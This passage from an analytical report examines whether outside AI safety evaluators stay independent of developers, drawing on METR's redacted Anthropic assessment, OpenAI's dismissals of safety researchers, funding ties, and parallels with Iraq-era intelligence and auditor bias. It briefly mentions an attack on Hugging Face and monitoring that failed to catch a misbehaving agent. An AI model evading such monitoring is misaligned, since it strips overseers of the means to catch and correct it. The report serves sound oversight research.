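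The site's operators disputed the study's conclusions. They argued that developers naturally release the version people like best, and that new votes correct a lucky score after the release. A developer that tests 27 versions may really find a better one, and more votes do reduce the effect of luck. But when a company runs a safety test privately, no later votes correct the published result. If a developer ran such a test many times with slightly different settings and reported the most reassuring result, outsiders could correct for the selection only if they knew how many times it had run the test.

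### What developers may cut or delay

When an outside group evaluates a model, its agreement with the developer determines what it can publish, and the terms vary. METR (2026) discloses that it drafted the summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version. Anthropic published the summary in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. METR's approval is some protection, but readers see only the final version, so they cannot tell what the draft said.

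Review of this kind can be harmless. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review was reasonable for a publication that was not meant as formal oversight.

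The embedded assessments of late 2026 are closer to formal oversight, so their terms matter more. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic gives its other evaluators more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's account of its terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms are sound in principle, but a finding can be both unfavorable and confidential, and outsiders will have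 trouble telling which prompted the request.

A short delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that the developer has not fixed yet. Delay does more harm when the report is about the speed of AI progress. Brinsa argues that oversight has to happen between an advance inside a company and its public disclosure. If a developer is progressing at twice its old rate, a three-month delay hides as much progress as the developer used to make in six months.

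OpenAI must confirm what employees tell Apollo unless Apollo can establish it independently, and this attestation rule could lead to uneven review. The rule applies equally to good and bad news, but a company may take an afternoon to confirm a reassuring remark and a month to have its lawyers review an embarrassing one. Apollo's right to report refusals helps, but it doesn't cover slow answers. Apollo could show such a pattern by publishing how many statements it submitted, how many OpenAI confirmed, and how long each answer took.

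METR has already tried a different remedy, publishing an assessment as it stood before and after the developer's changes. When Anthropic planned revisions to its February 2026 risk report, METR released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to rely on the original. In the original, which is harsher, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. In the CENTCOM and British dossier cases, the public could not compare versions until official inquiries obtained the drafts.

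### What Anthropic removed in November 2026

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest public case of heavy redaction. The work lasted eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR states at the top of the result that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

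METR discloses its redactions in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR either lists each redaction that mattered to its conclusions in the table or describes it at the relevant point in the text. Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence supports a conclusion and whether that evidence is public. The table cannot show how strong the withheld evidence is, and METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

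Readers can examine the benchmark analysis that produced the figure of 1.9, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, as Cotra notes. Mowshowitz regrets that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. These are two of the most important points for predicting what happens next, because they bear on whether the acceleration will compound or run into a limit.

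Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that METR's full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to make. This is possible, since METR relied heavily on the hidden material. But much of that material is ambiguous, so the missing pages might not settle the matter. Without them, readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR itself thinks is ideal.

The comparison with the 2002 white paper partly favors Anthropic. The white paper gave the public firm conclusions without the doubts, while METR stated its uncertainty. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that many people found alarming and that differed from the company's own public statement in August. But in both cases the public could not check the reasoning, and an organization with an interest in the outcome decided what to withhold.

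Anthropic's promise of "narrow" redactions is harder to assess. A company can limit its cuts to a narrow category, such as secrets that would help competitors, and still remove most of the important evidence if the assessment is about those secrets. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier document, Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the cuts in a later sabotage report against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. Such reviews are useful because the reviewer has seen both versions.

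Rules about redaction do not cover evidence that never enters the document. The February 2026 section on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. METR observed that the section still relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

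A developer can also remove a topic from an assessment before there are any findings to redact. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so the public knows about the dropped check, which a table of redactions would not have revealed.

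### The case for redaction

Anthropic defends the redactions mainly by arguing that the missing evidence would help its competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second point deserves serious consideration on safety grounds, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, a report that helped every developer speed up would add to the danger it was meant to measure.

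Anthropic has applied this reasoning to legislators as well as competitors. The chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to the company about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

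The argument from competition is weaker for a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models and can take evidence in private. A leak would still be hard to undo. But the US government let members of Congress read its classified estimate on Iraq under controlled conditions, and a company could arrange something similar for a few legislators or their technical advisers. Mowshowitz accepts redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supports a call for Congress to subpoena the full version.

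### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own judgments on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators'.

Cotra thinks producing concrete evidence is more urgent than checking the claims companies already make, because the field is still immature. An auditor can pass or fail a company if everyone agrees on the standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Developers' safety claims are also often too vague to verify or disprove.

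Publication would help other developers. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so their researchers learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents. These seldom contain enough detail for others to copy the methods. Publication could also let scientists outside the companies join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from moving fast than the companies do.

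Cotra's other reason is that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators. If a group investigates a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was thorough or friendly. Publishing the evidence as well would make it harder for developers to get away with hiring lenient evaluators. METR, Cotra's own employer, did not fully meet this standard even in its report on the Hugging Face attack, where it described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code.

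Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions, so the disagreement with Anthropic is about how much to withhold. That should depend on the kind of evidence. Once a company has fixed the hole, a description of how its monitoring failed to notice a misbehaving agent helps other developers make their systems safer and tells them little about building stronger ones. An account of which research methods produced the largest gains helps them build stronger systems but tells them little about safety. METR's November assessment was mostly about the second kind of evidence, which makes it an unusually hard case for transparency. A company would have much less justification for redacting a report on its safeguards as heavily.

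Even in the hard case, there are options between publishing everything and publishing only the verdict. Anthropic could let METR give rough ranges for the hidden measures, or state whether each one pointed toward faster or slower progress. A statement that algorithmic progress had sped up by between 50% and 150% would give competitors little help in copying the work, but it would help readers a good deal in judging how well the evidence supported METR's conclusion. Anthropic could also set a date for releasing each item, since most technical secrets lose their value as competitors catch up.

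### Verdict on the AI case

Developers' redactions have limited what evaluators could publish (**documented**). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though its stated reason may well be sincere. Selective reporting of scores is also **documented**, but only for capability rankings. It is **plausible** that developers review unwelcome safety findings more than welcome ones, or redact evidence because it is embarrassing. They have the opportunity and a motive, but no public case shows them doing either.

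## Jobs, money and future access

Evaluators may write a milder report, leaving the developer nothing to redact, if they expect an unwelcome finding to lose them a job, a grant or the next invitation to evaluate.

People learn what to expect mostly by watching what happens to their colleagues. An analyst who sees a colleague lose a job over an unwelcome finding can, without being told to, avoid the subject, stop looking once the evidence seems good enough, or choose the softer of two accurate words. Some do this knowingly to protect their careers. Others sincerely see the evidence as weaker than they would if they had nothing at stake, so asking them whether they felt pressure won't reveal the bias.

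### The Tren de Aragua assessment

Curlee, who passed on the White House's 2025 question about the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, recalls that Stephen Miller's wording matched the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 almost word for word. That law lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country, but only in a declared war or when a foreign government carries out or threatens an invasion. The government had last used it in the Second World War, to intern Japanese, German and Italian nationals. If intelligence analysts had found that Venezuela's government sent the gang to invade, the administration would have had the fact it needed to use the law.

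In February the agencies judged that it had not. President Donald Trump invoked the act in March anyway, declaring that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, then pressed Michael Collins, acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, to "rethink" the analysis. The New York Times later reported emails in which Kent asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president.

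In its memorandum of 7 April, the council kept the main conclusion that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States. The FBI partly disagreed because its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The memorandum became public in early May and undercut the administration's case in court. Within ten days, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

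*Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, by Tompkins, quotes Gabbard's office as saying the dismissals were necessary "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community." The administration accused the analysts of politicization, which is what its critics saw in the dismissals. The charge was not absurd, since analysts do sometimes skew their findings, but the memorandum and the reported emails are better evidence of pressure on the analysts than of bias by them. The memorandum included the FBI's disagreement, and the emails were about how opponents might use the document.

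### Effects on other analysts

Collins and his colleagues did not give in to the pressure, so it did not distort the assessment. It could only have affected what other analysts later wrote or decided not to write. Curlee believes it did, writing that "the lesson reached every desk" after these dismissals and a series of revoked security clearances.

This effect is very hard to observe. Tompkins, an intelligence coordinator at the US energy regulator who takes no side on the dismissals, points out that nobody can read a report that analysts never drafted. Readers who dislike an assessment can also always suspect honest analysts of withholding something. Curlee notes that the White House seemed unprepared when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, but that is weak evidence that analysts kept silent, because officials who ignored a clear warning would have seemed just as unprepared.

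Tompkins offers a small piece of evidence that analysts adjust to their audience. Over fifteen years of the agencies' annual threat assessment, the prominence of subjects such as climate change and immigration has varied with how receptive the administration was likely to be. Some of this is proper, since presidents are entitled to set priorities. Tompkins also advises analysts with an unwelcome conclusion to consider presenting it as a list of warning signs, which may make it "palatable enough to survive publication and consumption." That may be the best way to get a warning through, but analysts who do it are still adjusting to the consequences they expect, and readers who receive only the list may not realize that the analysts have already reached a conclusion.

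### How auditors come to favor their clients

Psychologists have studied this kind of adjustment most closely in financial auditors. A company chooses and pays the firm that checks its accounts, and the auditors may hope to keep the contract, sell the company other services or work there one day. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that deliberate corruption explains less of auditors' bias than people assume. They call the usual process moral seduction, because auditors gradually become biased without noticing.

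Bias begins with a preference for one answer. People tend to accept a welcome conclusion if the evidence permits it, but an unwelcome one only if the evidence compels it. Accounting rules leave much to judgment, so an auditor can do this without breaking any rule. An auditor who accepts a doubtful figure one year will find it awkward to reject a slightly worse one the next, because that would expose the earlier mistake. Each concession is small, and the auditor never decides to mislead anyone.

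*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment on this in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company they were auditing, and half by an outside firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules. No real client or fee was involved, so imagining the relationship was enough to change the auditors' judgment.

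The auditors might have been saying what they thought a client would want to hear. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in a later experiment by also asking participants for their private judgments and rewarding accuracy. The private judgments leaned toward the participants' own side too, which suggests that the participants believed what they were saying.

When people learn which side they are on also affects how they judge evidence. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues asked people playing the two sides in a lawsuit to predict what a judge would award. The gap between the two sides' predictions was less than half as large when participants learned their roles after reading the evidence instead of before. Evaluators may therefore benefit from agreeing on how to interpret a result before anyone knows whether it will please the developer, although they would still know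 who had invited them.

Evidence from real audits is more mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees auditors earned from a client for non-audit work and their willingness to warn that the client might fail. Auditors have reputations to protect and face lawsuits if they miss something. AI evaluators have reputations too, but the law on what a careful evaluation requires is much less settled.

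### Why disclosure may not be enough

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let readers allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participants' estimates were accurate, and others earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when participants didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did.

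Participants who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with worse estimates. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating to a warned audience was acceptable, or they may have raised their figures to offset the discount they expected.

Concealing conflicts would still be a mistake, since nobody can remove a conflict they don't know about. Disclosure works better when readers can also check the evidence, which they couldn't do with the jar. In AI, a disclosed conflict should therefore worry readers most when an assessment is heavily redacted.

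### Employees who test their own company's models

Internal evaluators depend on the developer for their salary and usually for part of their savings, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $60,000 if a delayed launch lowered the share price by 3%. Few internal test results would move the price that much, so the risk of losing their job or next promotion probably influences evaluators more.

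Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologized and the company dropped the terms. The next month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better whistleblower protection, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight."

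The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

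OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific violations or link them to METR.

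The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. He believed OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

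These accounts do not settle who was right. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have broken a rule about what to share. OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for saying little about former employees. Nobody has shown that it dismissed the three because of anything they found.

The dismissals could make other employees cautious whichever account is true. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes an open letter of 8 October, in which the three dismissed researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week earlier. If employees know only that a colleague spoke to an outside evaluator and lost his job, and not which rule, if any, he broke, they may avoid the evaluator altogether. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing individuals by publishing examples of what staff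 may tell an evaluator.

The letter also raised the concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting outsiders' access. OpenAI kept working with METR and announced a new agreement with it the next month. There is no public evidence that the dismissals led to OpenAI's rule limiting which employees Apollo Research may talk to freely, but staff who remembered the dismissals would have more reason to follow that rule strictly.

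### David Robinson's resignation

Around the same time, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, quit the company. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches in three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

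Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. No reports connect Robinson's departure to the three dismissals.

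The published accounts contain no evidence that anyone made Robinson change a finding. His criticism is better evidence of haste than of career pressure. Resignations can still affect later reports, because the employees most troubled by a company's methods are the most likely to leave. If their successors are more comfortable with those methods, the reports may become milder without anyone changing their mind.

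### Payment and free computing

Third-party evaluators can refuse a developer's money, as METR does. METR says it is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR accepts free computing in the form of tokens, the units of text for which developers charge customers who use their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so a gift worth millions of dollars is hardly different from cash. METR cannot spend tokens on salaries, so they are less useful than money, but they do save it a large expense.

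METR's recent fundraising makes this dependence less serious. The $400,000 of computing used in its Hugging Face investigation would be less than 1% of the new commitments, so METR could have paid for that work itself, but it could not have bought permission to read OpenAI's internal transcripts. A developer's main leverage over a well-funded evaluator is therefore control over access. A smaller group that relies on free credits could lose both the credits and the access.

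Donors may have preferences too. Many people who give to AI safety organizations are worried about the technology, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might have more trouble raising money. This could partly offset the developer's influence, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### The next invitation

No law requires Anthropic to keep METR on its premises. Gyges argues that METR's staff know this, and know the company can remove them if they don't "play nice." METR could not compel Anthropic to keep its promise of an ongoing arrangement. Anthropic has compared METR's team to bank examiners, but bank examiners don't need an invitation from the bank.

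Invitations can skew the record even if no evaluator softens a word. Suppose half of a developer's evaluators are strict and reach an unwelcome finding in 60% of borderline cases, while the other half are lenient and do so in 20%. The developer always invites an evaluator back after a welcome finding, but only half the time after an unwelcome one. In each round it keeps

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the strict evaluators, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the lenient ones.

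After five rounds, 17% of the strict evaluators and 59% of the lenient ones remain. The share of borderline cases that end in an unwelcome finding has dropped from 40% to 29%, even though every evaluator could truthfully say that nobody had influenced its work.

METR's history does not fit this pattern so far. It received much deeper access to Anthropic after criticizing the February 2026 risk report, and it still disagreed with the company publicly in November. OpenAI also signed a new agreement after METR's critical report on the Hugging Face attack. But METR is the best-known evaluator, so dropping it would have attracted attention. A developer could stop inviting a less prominent group without anyone noticing.

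An evaluator may also know that the developer can block a report entirely. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. They also said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work. This is good evidence about what happened after they finished a draft, but it cannot show whether knowing about the veto affected what they wrote in it. METR expected different terms for later work.

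### Friends, job offers and investors

AI safety is a small field, and evaluators often know the people whose work they examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that comparable ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

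Gyges also reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the center from which METR split off, and later funded a program at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the donors meant the RAND money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

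Such links could bias evaluators in either direction. Friendship with a company's staff might make an evaluator gentler, while membership in a community that fears AI might make the same person harsher. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk.

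People also move between evaluators and developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites METR's disclosures to show that one member of the team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there during the work. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Evaluators need people who understand how AI companies work, and many of those people will have worked at one. Job talks during an assessment are harder to defend than past employment, because that person could step aside until the talks end.

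In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which sold tools for testing AI applications. Humanloop was not an outside safety evaluator, so the deal did not affect any independent assessment. But investors in a for-profit evaluator may hope for a similar deal, and AI companies are obvious buyers.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded evaluator the following year. If Anthropic still owns a stake, it has a financial interest in a firm that examines its competitor, and Goodfire might have a reason to be too hard on OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire's work.

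### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. The research group Epoch AI launched it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement.

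Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the agreement had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems and solutions it could access.

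When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The December result came from a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the April score does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. But the secrecy itself did harm, because mathematicians could not decide whether they wanted to work on an OpenAI project, and readers of the first results could not take the company's role into account.

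### METR's conflict policy and its critics

METR says it tries to remove conflicts of interest and discloses the rest in its reports. Its policy asks staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman accepts that test but doubts that METR and similar groups pass it, given their links to AI companies and to the same donors. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies and a charity funded by oil investors.

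A broad test like this can catch conflicts that a checklist misses. In its published standard, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time. METR could answer no even with one evaluator in job talks, though it disclosed the talks without being required to by the checklist. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

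Research on auditors suggests that people with a conflict of interest underestimate its effect on them, so METR's staff are poorly placed to judge what a reasonable outsider would think. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be a cheap improvement, although the accountants would also be working for the organization they were judging.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would also rule out other significant business with the developer and any reward that depends on the findings. These rules would not stop a developer from quietly choosing a different evaluator next time. Evaluators could be more secure if someone other than the developer appointed and paid them.

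### How to tell an effect from a motive

Most of the critics' evidence shows that evaluators have reasons to please developers, but not that any finding would have been different without those reasons. Bak-Coleman says the concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it, not the intentions of individuals. That is a fair reason to reform the arrangements. To show that ties to developers changed a finding, researchers would need to know what an evaluator without those ties would have concluded from the same evidence.

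Researchers have made such a comparison in medicine. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined many studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than the others. This difference could only be detected across many studies, and the usual checks of study quality did not explain it.

There are too few AI evaluations to use the same approach. Independent evaluators might, for example, reach a reassuring conclusion in 50% of ambiguous cases and dependent ones in 65%, an increase as large as the one found among the 139 auditors. Researchers would then need about 170 judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. METR has listed only 15 evaluation reports in total.

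An experiment could measure how evaluators respond to the prospect of future work, without waiting years for enough real reports. Researchers could give all the evaluators the same anonymized transcripts, then tell half the evaluators that the developer would choose who got the next assessment and the other half that an outside body would. With five cases each, 34 evaluators per group would supply 170 judgments per group, though the researchers would want more people because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

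Real assessments could still provide some evidence. If evaluators' reassuring conclusions later proved wrong much more often than their alarming ones, and people had checked both equally hard, that would suggest a bias toward the developer. Evaluators could also keep dated lists of the questions they considered and dropped, with their reasons. A change in those lists soon after a colleague lost access or began discussing a job would be more informative than edits to a draft, because people who expect trouble adjust what they examine before they start writing.

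### Verdict on the AI case

A developer's funding agreement kept an evaluator from telling the public who paid for its work on FrontierMath, a test of ability, not safety (**documented**). It is only **plausible** that the fear of losing a job, free computing or future access has softened a safety finding. Internal and third-party evaluators both have such motives, and the OpenAI dismissals may have strengthened them, but no public case shows that they changed a finding.

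## Whether pressure changed the findings

Before the Iraq war, policymakers questioned the US intelligence agencies hard, and the agencies' judgments on Iraqi weapons turned out to be badly wrong. Two official inquiries found no evidence that pressure had changed those judgments, but former officers and scholars have disputed this ever since. Much of the dispute is about what would count as evidence, and the same problem arises when an AI developer and its evaluators deny that pressure affected a finding.

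### What the inquiries asked

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) draws on more than 200 interviews. At a closed hearing in June 2003, the chairman, Pat Roberts, asked the main drafters of the 2002 weapons estimate whether they had felt pressure to make their judgments fit an administration's policies, and whether any assessment had changed as a result. Senior officials from the intelligence agencies were in the room. Committee staff put similar questions to analysts throughout the inquiry, and none said that pressure had affected the work on Iraqi weapons.

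One analyst did report pressure at the hearing, but it concerned Cuba. He said an under secretary of state had berated him for rewriting part of a speech and later tried to have him moved to other work. Another analyst, from the Defense Intelligence Agency, said people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, but he could give no example of this affecting assessments of Iraq. He did recall that after an official objected to the word "assassinated" in a briefing on Israel, he never used it again. This changed only his wording, while the committee was looking for changed judgments.

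The WMD Commission, a bipartisan panel appointed by President George W. Bush, interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials. Its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) reports that the weapons analysts all said political pressure had never changed their judgments. The commission also cited an inquiry by the CIA's ombudsman for politicization, who had interviewed analysts in confidence and found no such case. But that inquiry was about the CIA's slowness to revise its views after the invasion, so it is weak evidence about the pre-invasion estimate.

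Both inquiries had other limits. The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily briefs, and the committee postponed examining whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. The commission saw some of the briefs, but it had no mandate to study how policymakers used intelligence and took no testimony under oath.

The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the committee was unanimous about the agencies' failures but split along party lines on pressure. Three Democrats, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, argued that officials' public claims before the estimate were so definite that analysts felt pushed to match them. They did not think it was a coincidence that the errors "all broke in one direction." But a single false assumption shared by all the analysts would also have produced errors in one direction.

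### How much the denials prove

Suppose an inquiry interviews 20 analysts and starts by assuming a 50% chance that influence changed their judgments. If there was no influence, nobody will report any. If there was, the chance that nobody reports it depends on whether the analysts noticed it and dared to say so. The table assumes that each analyst decides independently whether to report it.

| Kind of influence | Chance that each analyst reports it | Chance that all 20 deny it | Suspicion after 20 denials |
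|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to change a conclusion | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Signals that analysts noticed but feared to mention | 5% | 36% | 26% |
| Adjustments that analysts hardly noticed | 1% | 82% | 45% |

The reporting rates are invented, but any similar figures would give the same pattern. Unanimous denials are strong evidence that analysts weren't given orders, but almost no evidence that they didn't adjust their findings unconsciously. The inquiries therefore probably settled the cruder accusation, that officials had told analysts what to write about weapons.

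### Pillar's reply

In a PBS interview reposted in Truthdig's *CIA Veteran*, Paul Pillar said that both inquiries had missed the issue of politicization. He argues that most distortion happens without any signal from above, in which case analysts could honestly deny having felt pressure. He also thinks very few cases can be proved, because nobody can show what the same agency would have said under a different policy.

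This explains why the denials are weak evidence, but it also makes his own claim hard to test. If he would expect the same denials with or without pressure, he needs other evidence for his claim.

The two sides also use the word "politicization" differently. The WMD Commission found managers who rewarded judgments that fit the consensus. Energy Department analysts also told it that their department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The commission called this poor management and conventional wisdom. Pillar counts bending an assessment to fit conventional wisdom as politicization, even if no policymaker is involved.

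They agree on more than this suggests. The national intelligence officer for the region, a post Pillar held at the time, told the commission that a "zeitgeist" of official interest in Iraq's weapons had surrounded the analysts. He added that he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion with the intelligence they had. So even a leading critic of the inquiries seems to accept that the agencies would have believed in the weapons without pressure. The remaining dispute is over how certain they would have sounded and how hard they would have looked for another explanation of Saddam Hussein's behavior.

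### Timing judgments against commitments

Rovner relies more on dates than on analysts' memories. If pressure hardened the assessments, they should have hardened when leaders committed themselves in public, even with little new evidence. This is largely what happened in Britain. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee was still frank about how little it knew, and Tony Blair told his cabinet much the same. In April Blair's staff began planning a public case against Iraq. A June draft stated flatly that Saddam had chemical weapons and omitted the admissions made in March. By late August the committee also relied more heavily in its own assessments on the premise that Iraq had such weapons, though it still knew little about Iraq's work since 1998.

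That is good evidence of influence, but it does not apply to every judgment. The committee had become more worried about biological weapons in April 2000, and again in February 2002, because of reports about mobile laboratories. The reports were false, but they arrived before Blair's public campaign, so the campaign cannot explain their effect on the committee.

The American record is also mixed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Jessica Mathews, the endowment's president, argued in a statement it published that year that the many departures from normal practice were hard to explain any other way.

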